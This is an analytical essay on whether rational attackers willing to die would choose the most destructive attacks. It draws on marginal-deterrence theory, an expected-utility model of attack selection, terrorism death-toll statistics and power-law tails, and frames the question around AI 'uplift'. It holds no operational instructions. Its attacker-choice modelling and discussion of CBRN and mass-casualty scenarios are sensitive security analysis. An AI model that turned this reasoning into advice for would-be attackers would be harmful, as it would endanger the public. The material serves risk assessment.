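# Would rational malicious actors choose the most destructive attacks?

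## The argument that a willing attacker would choose the worst attack

Researchers who study terrorism and the economics of crime, and more recently people who assess how artificial intelligence (AI) could be misused, have asked how attackers choose among possible attacks. One argument holds that a rational attacker who is willing to die or spend life in prison to hurt others should choose the most destructive attack available. Such a person has already accepted the heaviest penalty a state can impose, so a more destructive attack would bring no greater penalty.

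Terrorist attacks are mostly small. The Global Terrorism Index counted 5,582 deaths in 2,944 incidents in 2025, fewer than two deaths per incident, according to Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge*. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern Branwen infers what attackers want from such figures. Branwen argues that since deadlier methods exist, either terrorists are stupid or killing is not the most important thing to them, and favors the second explanation.

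That inference is too quick, because death tolls would also stay low if attackers tried to kill far more people and failed, if large attacks had greater drawbacks for them than an outsider can see, or if they never weighed one attack against another. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If few attackers want mass death, a tool that makes people more capable will mostly help attackers do what they already do. If some attackers do want mass death and lack only the ability, the same tool could enable them to cause it. Researchers who study AI misuse use *uplift* to mean the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using an AI system, compared with other tools.

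### Terms

A *malicious actor* is a person or group that sets out to harm others, whether for politics, money, revenge, fame or the harm itself. Terrorists are a narrower group, and official definitions of them differ. Mappr's *Mapped*, a country-by-country digest of the Global Terrorism Index, gives the index's definition as deliberate violence by a non-state actor who wants to frighten or pressure people besides the direct victims, and whose motive is political, religious, economic or similar. European Union law, which the Council of the European Union cites in a 2026 document, covers criminal acts that may seriously damage a country or an international organisation and are committed with a terrorist aim. Neither definition requires a minimum number of deaths. Under the index's definition, terrorists harm their victims to influence other people, and it is an open question whether more victims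 would influence those people better. A man who shoots former colleagues purely out of revenge is a malicious actor, but neither definition would count him as a terrorist.

A *lone actor* plans and carries out an attack without direction from an organisation. A *mass-casualty attack* is one meant to kill or injure many people, though researchers use different thresholds. *CBRN weapons* are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They dominate discussion of the worst cases because a few of them could kill on a scale that guns and ordinary explosives cannot. The *severity* of an attack is how much harm it does if it succeeds, usually measured in deaths.

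"Rational" is the word most likely to mislead, because in economics and decision theory it does not imply approval. A rational person pursues his or her own aims consistently, whatever they are. A methodical murderer can be rational in this sense, and a person who keeps defeating his own plans is irrational even if he is kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Some philosophers go further and hold that practical rationality is nothing more than taking suitable means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* points out that, on that view, refusing to act morally is not irrational when acting morally does not serve the person's ends.

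Rationality in this sense does not require selfishness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of someone who would rather sacrifice his own life than let his child die. Dying for a cause therefore does not prove that someone is irrational. Nor does a rational-choice model imply that people consciously calculate. It describes a pattern of choices, which a person can follow by instinct or habit.

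### From sheep-stealing to marginal deterrence

The argument about willing attackers is a special case of an old argument about thieves. English courts could once hang a person for stealing goods worth more than a shilling, and sheep-stealing was a capital crime until the reforms of the 1820s. A thief who faced hanging either way might as well take the full-grown animal, hence the saying that one might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb. *Hanged for a Sheep as a Lamb*, on World Wide Words, traces the saying to John Ray's 1678 collection of proverbs.

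In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, the eighteenth-century Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria made the same thought a principle for legislators. If the law equally punishes two crimes that injure society in different degrees, he wrote, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater". He applied this to cases where the greater crime brings the greater advantage, a condition that people who repeat the point tend to drop. Beccaria wanted a scale of punishments to match the scale of crimes. Jeremy Bentham, in *The Rationale of Punishment*, agreed with the maxim but found it "more oracular than instructive" until someone explained how to measure the proportion.

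Twentieth-century economists asked why the law should not punish every offence as severely as possible. An offender considers the expected punishment, roughly the chance of punishment times its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts about as much as a certain $100 fine. Writing a heavier penalty into the law costs much less than catching more offenders. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, answered that imposing the maximum penalty for small crimes leaves no heavier penalty for large ones. If the state executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives the assailant no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000". Discouraging a worse crime by punishing it more heavily than a lesser one is called *marginal deterrence*, and it is lost when all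 crimes carry the same penalty.

Stigler also gives the mathematics, in a footnote, using a formula from Gary Becker, whose 1968 article on crime and punishment he was building on. Write Y for the money an offender gains, f for the fine, q for the probability of detection and conviction, and U for the value the offender puts on a sum of money. The expected value of the offence is then

q·U(Y − f) + (1 − q)·U(Y).

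If q and f are fixed, this expression grows with Y, so anyone who steals at all should steal as much as possible. According to the footnote, both q and f rise with Y in practice "to prevent this incitement to larger crime". Courts sentence big thieves more heavily, and police pursue them harder. Stigler's condition for marginal deterrence is that expected punishment must grow at least as fast as expected gain as crimes get larger, so that a larger crime never brings more net profit than a smaller one.

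In this framework, large crimes have another advantage, because the risk of being caught grows with the number of offences. If each offence carries a 10 per cent chance of detection, ten offences carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one detection, so a criminal does better with rare attempts at very large sums than with frequent small ones. This reasoning applies most strongly to a person who expects to die in the attack and so will make only one attempt. But Stigler observes that prospective victims also take precautions, and that Fort Knox is harder to enter than a liquor store. More severe attacks are usually less likely to succeed, and much of the argument about willing attackers depends on how much less likely.

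There is evidence that marginal deterrence works on ordinary offenders. California's Three Strikes law steeply raised sentences for people with earlier serious convictions, which made their penalties depend less on the gravity of the new crime. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) estimated from criminal records that the law cut participation in crime by 20 per cent among offenders who faced a second strike and by 28 per cent among those who faced a third. But the crimes that third-strike offenders did commit were nine percentage points more likely to be violent. Some offenders also moved their activity to neighbouring states with milder laws. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found a similar pattern in Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. More kidnappings ended in death after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which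 brought it closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed after a later law raised the penalty for murder.

Thieves and kidnappers usually want money and hope to stay free, so these findings apply to suicidal attackers only by analogy. Still, the Californian effect of nine percentage points is a real shift, but far smaller than if every offender had moved to the worst crime on the list. A flatter penalty removes one reason for restraint without giving a burglar any use for violence.

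How steeply penalties should rise with the seriousness of the crime is a separate question, and economists have not simply sided with Beccaria on it. Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, ask whether the more serious crime should always bring the more severe punishment. In the model of Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, people choose among levels of a harmful activity, and the best policy lets expected penalties rise more slowly than harm at the lower end and leaves some very minor acts legal. Both papers concern what a state should do, whereas the argument about attackers uses this literature's picture of the offender as someone who decides how bad a thing to do as well as whether to do it.

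### The four premises

To get from sheep to massacres, the argument needs four premises.

- Aims: the actor values more destruction over less, without limit.
- Cost: what the actor personally stands to lose does not rise with the severity of the attack.
- Means: the actor knows of worse attacks than the common ones and could carry them out.
- Choice: the actor compares the options and takes the one that serves the aim best.

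If all four hold, the actor chooses the most destructive attack available, subject to a complication about probabilities that the arithmetic below brings out.

The proverb supplies only the premise that the worse crime brings no greater punishment. The other three premises are obvious in the thief's case, since a sheep is worth more than a lamb to anybody, both animals are in the same field, and comparing them takes no effort. None of them is obvious for an attacker. "More money is better" is close to a truism, but "more deaths are better, however many there have been already" is a strong claim about a particular person's mind. The most destructive weapons are also much harder to obtain than a knife.

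Readiness to die is evidence mainly for the cost premise, though people often mistake it for evidence of all four premises. People have died for causes that a massacre would have ruined, and someone may want to die in a fight with the police while caring very little how many others die. Even for the cost premise, the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a person may value things other than his own life and liberty and because, as the economist Bryan Caplan has remarked, few people who profess belief in a martyr's reward ever act on it.

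A *harm maximiser* is an actor who satisfies the aims premise in its pure form, always preferring more deaths to fewer and giving each further death the same weight as the last. The argument is strongest for such an actor. How many exist is an empirical question that reasoning about penalties cannot settle.

### The choice as a formula

Suppose the actor picks, from the attacks that come to mind, the attack *a* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

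p(a)·v(h(a)) − c(a).

The symbols stand for these things:

- p(a) is the probability that attack *a* succeeds, as the actor judges it;
- h(a) is the severity of the attack, in deaths if it succeeds;
- v is the value the actor places on that much harm, with v(0) = 0;
- c(a) is everything the attack costs the actor personally, in the same units as v, including punishment, death, money and months of preparation.

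This is ordinary expected utility theory with only two possible outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here an attack either succeeds and kills h(a) people or fails and kills nobody, and the actor bears the cost either way. Real attacks often succeed in part, and a cost such as a prison sentence may depend on the result, in which case c(a) has to be an average. The points that follow hold despite this simplification.

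Each premise corresponds to part of the formula. The aims premise is that v keeps rising as h grows, and the cost premise is that c(a) is the same for every attack. The means premise is that the actor's options include very severe attacks for which p(a) is well above zero. The choice premise is that the actor maximises the formula.

Now compare two attacks, *a* and *b*. The first is better for the actor when

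p(a)·v(h(a)) − p(b)·v(h(b)) > c(a) − c(b).

If every attack costs the same amount k, the right-hand side is k − k = 0, so the choice between attacks depends only on the probabilities and the value of the harm. This is the algebraic form of the proverb about the sheep and the lamb. More generally, adding the same number to the utility of every option never changes their ranking by expected utility.

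But the actor can also choose not to attack, and then k does not apply. If not attacking has value zero, attacking is worth it only when the best available p(a)·v(h(a)) exceeds k. Because k is the same for every attack, it affects whether the actor attacks but not which attack he chooses. Life imprisonment for every attack could therefore deter most would-be attackers without leading the rest to choose less destructive attacks. The Californian offenders Iyengar studied behaved in roughly this way. Fewer of them committed crimes, but those who did were more violent.

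The model also implies that a very high flat penalty k deters everyone except people for whom p(a)·v(h(a)) is unusually large, either because they place an extreme value on the harm or because they are overconfident about succeeding. The remaining attackers are fewer but, on average, more fanatical or more deluded than the people who were deterred. Overconfident attackers mostly fail, so these two traits lead to very different outcomes.

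### Severity and expected harm

"The worst attack" can mean the attack with the highest severity, which would kill the most people if everything went to plan, or the attack with the highest *expected harm*, which is severity multiplied by the probability of success. A harm maximiser who is rational in the sense of the formula ranks attacks by expected harm.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three attacks, A, B and C, all cost the actor the same. The table shows their scores for two actors: a harm maximiser, with v(h) = h, and an actor who values each additional death less than the one before, with v(h) = ln(1 + h), where ln is the natural logarithm.

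| Attack | Probability of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths (score for the harm maximiser) | Score with v = ln(1 + h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.001 |

The harm maximiser picks C, which will fail 9,999 times in 10,000. The other actor picks A by a wide margin. Both are rational, and they have the same options and the same beliefs about them, but they choose differently because they want different things.

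Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm in this way in 1738. He argued that each further ducat is worth less to a man the more he already has, so a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper should not. An attacker may likewise value each further death less as the total rises. With v = ln(1 + h), a success with C is worth about 6.4 times as much to the attacker as a success with A, although it kills 20,000 times as many people. This attacker would prefer C only if its probability of success rose from one in 10,000 to more than one in eleven.

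The harm maximiser's preference for C is fragile. If the true chance of success is one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, C and B tie at five expected deaths, and below that B is better, even though C is still the most severe attack. Hardly anyone could tell those two probabilities apart. An attacker can estimate how often an attack like A succeeds from its many precedents. For an attack with no precedents, the estimate is a guess, and the ranking of the options may depend entirely on it.

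The result would also change if more severe attacks took more effort and carried more risk. Suppose, in the harm maximiser's units, that effort and risk subtract 1 from A's score, 2 from B's and 9 from C's, because C takes years of work and exposes the plan to discovery. The net scores become 2, 3 and 1, and the harm maximiser switches to B. If they instead subtract 4 from every score, the net scores are −1, 1 and 6, so the harm maximiser still chooses C. If they subtract 12 from every score, all three are negative and no attack takes place.

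Taken literally, the aims premise implies some strange behaviour. Suppose a fourth option had a one in 100 million chance of killing all of the world's more than eight billion people. Its expected toll would be over 80 deaths, so the harm maximiser should drop A, B and C and spend a lifetime on a project that will almost certainly fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory, along with incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. One proposed remedy, which goes back to the Bernoullis' time, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. An actor who hates humanity as much as the harm maximiser does, but ignores any probability below one in a thousand, would pick B. So if some departures from expected utility are reasonable,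 even a person with unlimited destructive aims need not choose the long shot.

The example also shows that death tolls can be a misleading guide to attackers' motives. Imagine a thousand harm maximisers who each attempt C once, and a thousand actors with logarithmic values who each attempt A. The second group kills about 3,000 people. The harm maximisers have a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody, so an observer who counted only the dead would most likely conclude that they were harmless. Yet their expected toll is 10,000, more than three times as high, because of the one in ten chance that at least one of them succeeds. Statisticians say that harm has a *heavy tail* when rare, very large events account for much of the total. A historical record that covers a few decades and few attempts of this kind may contain no such event.

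### What would count against each premise

No observation of an attack can refute the formula itself. Decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, so almost any consistent pattern of choices maximises *some* v. An analyst who infers a logarithmic v from attack A and then uses that v to explain attack A is reasoning in a circle. The premises are easier to test, provided the evidence includes more than the size of the attack. Plans, options that the attackers discussed and rejected, and failed attempts are all more informative than the number of deaths.

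The best evidence against the aims premise would be an attacker who passed up a deadlier attack that they could have carried out with no more money, effort or risk. Examples would include advance warnings that let people leave a building, orders not to harm certain people, and stopping an attack while still able to continue. Statements of intent are weaker evidence, because a manifesto that calls for the end of civilisation may be a boast, and a group that claims to spare civilians may be protecting its reputation. Behaviour that puts the attacker at a disadvantage, such as a warning that gives police time to respond, is harder to fake.

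The cost premise is doubtful if people who accept their own death still avoid larger attacks because of what would follow for their families, their comrades or their cause. If the premise is wrong, we would also expect attackers to scale down their campaigns when states make it known that they will respond much more harshly to large attacks than to small ones. An escape plan is also relevant, since someone who means to get away has not yet accepted the highest penalty. The risk of detection is more ambiguous evidence. A large plot takes longer and needs more helpers, which gives the police more chances to find it. Whether to count this as a higher c or a lower p is partly a matter of convention, but it affects the attacker's choice either way.

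Failed attempts at mass killing, abandoned weapons projects, and fruitless searches for materials or expertise would be evidence against the means premise. They would also support the aims premise for the people involved, so it is a mistake to group them with small attacks by people who wanted small attacks. An attacker may also be able to carry out a worse attack but never have heard of it or taken it seriously. Information alone can remove this obstacle, but it cannot make up for a lack of ability.

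The choice premise fails if attackers do not compare their options. Someone who attacks within hours of a quarrel, using whatever weapon was in the house, has not ranked the alternatives, and someone who copies the last attack in the news has barely done so. A group that sticks to a familiar method after its own members have seen another method kill more people is either not maximising at all or maximising something other than deaths, and the two look the same from outside. The difference would show when an actor learned that a deadlier attack was within reach. An actor who wanted more deaths and had merely failed to compare should switch, while one who had no use for more deaths would carry on as before.

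## What terrorists have attacked, and with what

Most of the evidence about what attackers choose comes from event databases, which record each attack's date, place, weapon, target and number of deaths. Compilers rely mainly on news reports. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database covers attacks since 1970. The best-known statistical studies use an older collection, begun in 1968, from the RAND Corporation and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). The newest worldwide figures come from TerrorismTracker, a commercial database of more than 66,000 incidents since 2007, according to the web page for the *Global Terrorism Index*, which the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney, publishes every year. The European Union's police agency, Europol, collects member states' reports of attacks, including those that police stopped.

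### Death tolls

The typical terrorist attack kills nobody. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyses 28,445 attacks from 1968 to June 2006 listed in the MIPT database. Only 9,101 of them, about 32 per cent, had a recorded death, so the median toll was zero. About 62 per cent had no recorded deaths or injuries. The mean was 1.4 deaths per attack, and the largest toll was 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001.

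Recent European figures look similar. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which attackers completed 22, police foiled 20 and three failed. The completed attacks killed six people, so at least 16 of the 22 killed nobody. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 58 attacks in 2024, of which attackers completed 34, and five deaths.

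The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) lists the 20 deadliest attacks of 2025, all of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The worst, an assault on a military position in Burkina Faso in October, killed 120 soldiers. The deadliest attack worldwide in 2024 killed 237 people, and in 2023 Hamas killed 1,150 people in Israel in a single day.

### Weapons and targets

Explosives and guns dominate the worldwide record. In the Global Terrorism Database's entries for 1970 to 2017, attackers used explosives in about half of all attacks and firearms in about a third. Fire accounts for some 6 per cent, and knives and other hand weapons for about 2 per cent. Vehicles used as weapons are a tiny fraction. In the European Union in 2025 knives came first. Europol's breakdown covers foiled and failed attacks as well as completed ones:

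| Method | Attacks in the EU, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | 15 | 33% |
| Bombing | 11 | 24% |
| Arson | 7 | 16% |
| Shooting | 5 | 11% |
| Damage to property | 2 | 4% |
| Vehicle ramming | 1 | 2% |
| Not specified | 4 | 9% |

Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. Civilians were the most frequent targets, followed by police officers and police buildings. But left-wing and anarchist groups in Italy and Greece carried out half of the completed attacks (11), mostly against buildings and vehicles, and hurt nobody. Their targets included companies they accused of having ties to Israel. The nine completed jihadist attacks killed five people and injured 81. A count of attacks that killed nobody therefore combines deliberate property damage with failed attempts to kill.

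About half of the African attacks on the institute's list were assaults on soldiers or military positions, and in several of these the attackers took ammunition or vehicles. Most of the others were raids on villages or on people gathered at a mosque, a church or a funeral. The attackers used guns, blades and fire, and in one case a car bomb.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons account for about 0.2 per cent of the Global Terrorism Database's entries for 1970 to 2017, and most of those were chemical. Because completed CBRN attacks are so few, researchers at the University of Maryland built a separate database, Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), which also covers plots and attempts to acquire materials. It therefore includes groups that tried to obtain a CBRN weapon but never used one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made the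 best-known attempt, was among the groups that did want mass death.

### The heavy tail

A few attacks cause a large share of all terrorism deaths. In the MIPT data, the attack on New York caused about 7 per cent of the deaths over 38 years. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 caused 13 per cent of that year's deaths in the institute's count. Even in 2025, a year without an attack on that scale, the 20 deadliest attacks, 0.7 per cent of the incidents, caused 23 per cent of the deaths.

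Clauset and colleagues described this pattern with a *power law*, a formula in which the probability of an attack with x deaths is proportional to x raised to a negative power:

p(x) ∝ x^(−α).

The exponent α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. For deaths they estimated α at 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. The formula applies only to attacks that killed at least 12 people. There were 547 of these, 6 per cent of the deadly attacks and 2 per cent of all attacks. Within that group, the probability that an attack kills at least x people is

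P(X ≥ x) = (x/12)^(−1.38).

Multiplying the death toll by ten therefore makes an attack about 24 times rarer, wherever on the curve one starts:

| Deaths | Share of attacks with 12 or more deaths | Number expected among 547 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | all | 547 |
| 120 or more | 1 in 24 | 23 |
| 1,200 or more | 1 in 575 | 1 |
| 12,000 or more | 1 in 13,800 | 0.04 |

Quantities such as human height do not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues calculated that if Americans' heights did, with roughly the real average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

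The exponent also determines how much of the harm the largest attacks cause. The deadliest fraction q of attacks in the tail accounts for a share q^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the tail's deaths. With α = 2.38, the deadliest tenth causes 53 per cent of those deaths and the deadliest hundredth causes 28 per cent. The second figure would be 35 per cent with an exponent of 2.3 and 22 per cent with 2.5. On the fitted curve, attacks with 12 or more deaths kill 44 people on average, so the 547 attacks of that size would account for about 60 per cent of all deaths in the database.

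With an exponent between 2 and 3, the average toll is finite but the variance is infinite. The average over any particular period therefore depends heavily on whether that period included a very large attack, and a quiet decade and a catastrophic one can come from the same distribution.

Was 11 September 2001 an outlier, then? It killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely at least one attack of that size was between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attack itself from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks, so that it could not influence the answer. From the remaining tolls they drew a random sample of the same size, with repeats allowed, and fitted a curve to its upper end. If F(x) is the fitted probability that an attack in the tail kills fewer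 than x people, and the sample has n attacks in its tail, the probability of at least one attack of size x is

1 − F(x)^(n+1).

They repeated this on many random samples for each of several kinds of curve and averaged the results. The estimated probability was between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the curve, so an attack of that size was less likely than not, but far from extremely improbable. The estimate was similar when they used only data up to 1998, before the attack.

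### How far the curve can be extended

The last row of the table above, on attacks with 12,000 deaths, is extrapolation, since no attack in the data killed nearly that many people. The curve's good fit to the data does not justify extending it to a million deaths to estimate the probability of such an attack.

One reason is that several curves fit the data about equally well. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal distribution, a common alternative to the power law whose tail eventually falls faster. Clauset and Woodard, using later data and a different test, found that neither the log-normal nor a third curve, the stretched exponential, fitted significantly better or worse than the power law. Even for an attack the size of 11 September, the choice of curve changes the estimate threefold. For larger attacks, the curves differ more, and there are no data to choose between them.

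The curve also has no upper limit, so it gives a small positive probability to an attack that kills more people than are alive. Real attacks run into limits long before that, such as the number of people in a building or the number an armed man can shoot before police arrive. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) points out that seismologists study large earthquakes by studying small ones, because both follow one power law and result from the same physical processes. But seismologists also have to limit the size of the earthquakes they consider possible on a fault, because faults have a finite length. And nobody has shown that stabbings and nuclear explosions are related in the way that small and large earthquakes are.

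Clauset and colleagues came close to claiming this when they concluded that major attacks should not need "qualitatively different explanations" from minor ones. The data support the weaker claim that a single curve describes the tolls of attacks with the weapons used so far. Almost all of those attackers used guns, explosives, fire, or objects at hand. A new kind of weapon could make very large attacks more common than the curve implies, or the difficulty of obtaining it could make them rarer. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that researchers lack tested models of how such events happen, a particular problem for CBRN attacks.

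Other statisticians had doubts even within the range of the data. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, summarised published replies to Clauset and Woodard, several of which questioned whether attacks are independent of one another and come from one unchanging distribution. Attacks plainly are not fully independent, since one campaign can produce dozens of them, and Clauset and colleagues themselves called the assumption an idealisation. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), one of the replies, objected that it is hard to say what a probability of 11 to 35 per cent means for a rare human act, and that past events alone are a poor basis for predicting such acts. These objections weaken forecasts built on the tail more than the finding that the tail is heavy, which is visible in the raw death tolls without fitting a model.

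### Two conclusions from the same low tolls

Gwern Branwen and the political scientist John Mueller both start from the fact that terrorists kill few people. Branwen concludes that terrorists mostly do not want to kill many, while Mueller concludes mainly that they cannot.

Branwen's *Terrorism Is Not Effective* compares terrorist groups with individual mass murderers, who have killed dozens of people with no organisation, little money and a few days' preparation. A group with a budget and years to prepare should kill far more people if that were its aim, but most groups kill fewer. Branwen argues that stupidity might explain one group's failure, but not the failure of nearly all groups over centuries. He also doubts that a preference for spectacle over deaths is enough to explain it, because the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people and still, in his recollection, caused more fear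 than the hijackings. He prefers the explanation that people join terrorist groups for the company, and choose plans that are exciting to talk about over dull ones that would work.

The comparison is flawed because Branwen took the mass murderers from a list of the deadliest cases on record. Those cases show how many people a simple attack can kill at worst, but little about how many it usually kills. The European figures are a better guide to the usual result. In 2025, lone actors completed nine attacks with blades in the European Union, and all 22 completed attacks there, whatever the weapon, killed six people in total. An attacker who wanted many deaths and chose a simple weapon would usually have failed.

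Some of Branwen's evidence also fits other explanations. He describes terrorists as impulsive, badly prepared and inconsistent in their planning. People like that may want a massacre but be unable to organise one, or may never have compared their options. This is evidence against the premises about means and choice at least as much as the premise about aims. Branwen also considers whether terrorists are playing a lottery, accepting many failures for the chance of one enormous success. He answers that for every 11 September there are dozens or hundreds of attacks that kill 10 or 20 people, or only the terrorist, but a lottery would produce the same pattern. The mean of 1.4 deaths per attack is better evidence against a lottery, because it includes the rare, very deadly attacks and is still low, although it also includes attacks by people who bombed empty buildings.

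In *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), Mueller argued that governments and the media exaggerate the threat. International terrorism then killed a few hundred people a year worldwide, and by his count fewer than 20 terrorist attacks in the twentieth century killed more than 100 people each. He thinks extreme events are more often aberrations than harbingers. For example, after a suitcase bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, nobody brought down an American carrier's plane that way in the years that followed. He also thinks most of the harm from terrorism comes from the reaction to it, and cites a study that found more than 1,000 people died on American roads in the last months of 2001 because they were afraid to fly. Mueller does not deny that some terrorists would like to do much worse, but he quotes the writer Russell Seitz, who insists that policy has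 to consider "the capacity for action" as well as intent.

Mueller and Stewart's *The Terrorism Delusion* reviews 50 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States that came to light in the decade after September 2001. Only seven reached an attack or an attempt. Three of the seven killed people, 16 in all, and in three others the attacker's bomb failed to work. The researchers who wrote up the 50 cases described nearly all of the plotters as incompetent, amateurish or worse. One man with links to al-Qaida scouted a famous bridge as a target but gave up because it looked too difficult. People indifferent to killing would not have tried to blow up airliners, so the plotters' failures are evidence of inability and are hard to reconcile with Branwen's conclusion.

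However, an undercover officer or informant was involved in almost half of the 50 cases, and Mueller and Stewart classify many of those plots as essentially the authorities' creation. When an undercover agent offers a man a large bomb, it is hard to tell how large an attack he would have chosen by himself. He was willing to accept mass killing, but he may never have looked for the means to do it.

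The heavy tail is also a problem for Mueller's argument. If the chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September was 11 to 35 per cent over 40 years, and stayed constant, any given decade had a 90 to 97 per cent chance of passing without one. A decade without such an attack is therefore likely anywhere in that range, and cannot show that 11 September was an aberration. This does not affect Mueller's point about overreaction, which concerns how governments respond to the attacks that do occur. But his claim that destruction is unlikely to escalate needs evidence about capacity, and the record of past tolls supplies only part of it.

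### What the databases leave out

Foiled plots are the largest gap in the data. The Global Terrorism Database includes an attack only if someone tried to carry it out, so most of Mueller and Stewart's 50 cases would not be included. Europol does count foiled attacks, which made up 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks it listed for 2025. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025 authorities foiled 68 per cent of plots that involved only adults and 97 per cent of those that involved a minor.

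The gap probably matters because larger plots are easier to discover, so police are likely to stop a larger share of them. According to the institute, lone attackers in the West were three times more likely to carry out an attack than groups of two or more. A list of attacks that took place will therefore make attackers look less ambitious than they were. How much less is unclear, because a plot that police stop early may have been little more than talk.

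The databases also combine isolated attacks with civil wars. Of the 158,987 deaths that the institute counts between 2007 and 2025, 98 per cent occurred in countries involved in a conflict at the time. Attacks in those countries killed 2.2 people on average, against 0.9 elsewhere. Individual countries differ even more. In 2025 the average attack killed 14 people in Burkina Faso and about 0.5 in Colombia, which had 442 attacks and 213 deaths. An insurgent army's assault on a barracks and a lone man's knife attack both count as "terrorist incidents", although the attackers have little in common as decision-makers. Mueller's figure of a few hundred deaths a year is much lower than the institute's 5,582, partly because he counted only international terrorism. He also remarks that people start to call terrorism war when it becomes extensive enough.

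This mixture also affects the tail. Many of the largest tolls come from organisations with hundreds of fighters, so the upper end of the curve may describe what armed groups do in wars and may be a poor guide to what one person could do in a peaceful country. The tail also depends on where compilers decide one attack ends and the next begins. The MIPT database splits 11 September into three events by location, while the institute's list of the deadliest attacks of 2025 counts raids on several villages in Burkina Faso over three days as one attack.

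The databases' most serious limitation for this question is that they record what happened, while the argument about willing attackers concerns what they were trying to do. A bomb that failed to explode in a crowd and a bomb placed in an empty office at night can both appear as attacks with no deaths. Branwen thinks luck played a large part in the outcome of 11 September, as do Mueller and Stewart, so even the largest death toll in the data may overstate what the attackers expected.

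### Why the record cannot tell unwilling from unable

One of the proposed explanations of the power law makes the difficulty exact. Clauset and colleagues suggested a simple model, which *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) summarises as a competition between states and terrorists over which planned attacks become real. Larger attacks are exponentially less likely to get through. A version of the idea takes only a few lines. Suppose the number of people an attack could kill grows exponentially with the time t spent preparing it, at rate a, so that x is proportional to e^(at). Suppose also that attackers start equally many plans of every length, and that police break plans up at a constant rate b, so that a share e^(−bt) of the plans of length t survive. The tolls of the attacks that take place then follow a power law with exponent

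α = 1 + b/a.

An exponent of 2.38 means that b is 1.38 times a. Under this explanation, large attacks are rare because police stop them, not because attackers lack ambition.

The algebra gives the same exponent without any policing if every plan succeeds but fewer attackers want to start the longer and deadlier ones, with their number falling with length as e^(−bt). Large attacks are then rare because few people want them. Death tolls can be used to estimate the ratio of b to a, but not to tell whether b measures policing, lack of skill, lack of interest or some mixture of these. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model* offers a third explanation for the same curve, in which terrorist cells merge and break up and an attack's severity depends on the size of the cell. More data on death tolls alone could not show which explanation is right.

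Comparing groups helps a little to separate intent from ability. According to the institute, religiously motivated attacks were just over a tenth of the 1,449 attacks in the West since 2007 but caused 527 of the 990 deaths, and jihadists caused nearly all of these. Per attack, they killed nearly ten times as many people as the rest. All the attackers faced the same police forces in the same countries and had access to largely the same weapons, so ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Many of the others evidently were not trying to kill as many people as they could. But some jihadists also had training or guidance from an organisation, and the figures do not separate the effect of this help from that of intent. Europol also gives both explanations for the simple attacks in its report. It observes that terrorism "is not always intended to cause large numbers of casualties", and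 that crude methods may reflect inexperience or the lack of a supporting network.

The evidence is better when an attacker's other actions show what it was able to do. In Burkina Faso, armed groups killed 996 civilians in 2024 and 157 in 2025, while the number of soldiers and police they killed rose from 419 to 643, in fewer attacks. Groups that could overrun army bases could still massacre villagers. The institute attributes the fall in civilian deaths to jihadists in the region trying to win over the population and consolidate the territory they had taken. Other changes, such as a shift towards attacking supply routes, may have contributed, but the fall is hard to explain by weakness.

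## Aims that more destruction would not serve

Jihadists in Burkina Faso apparently killed fewer villagers in 2025 because they wanted the villagers' support. A group in that position would reject a bigger massacre even if it was no harder to carry out and was certain to succeed. The argument about willing attackers rests on the assumption that more deaths are always better. Whether that assumption holds for other attackers depends on what they hope to gain by killing people.

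### Jenkins's dictum and his revision of it

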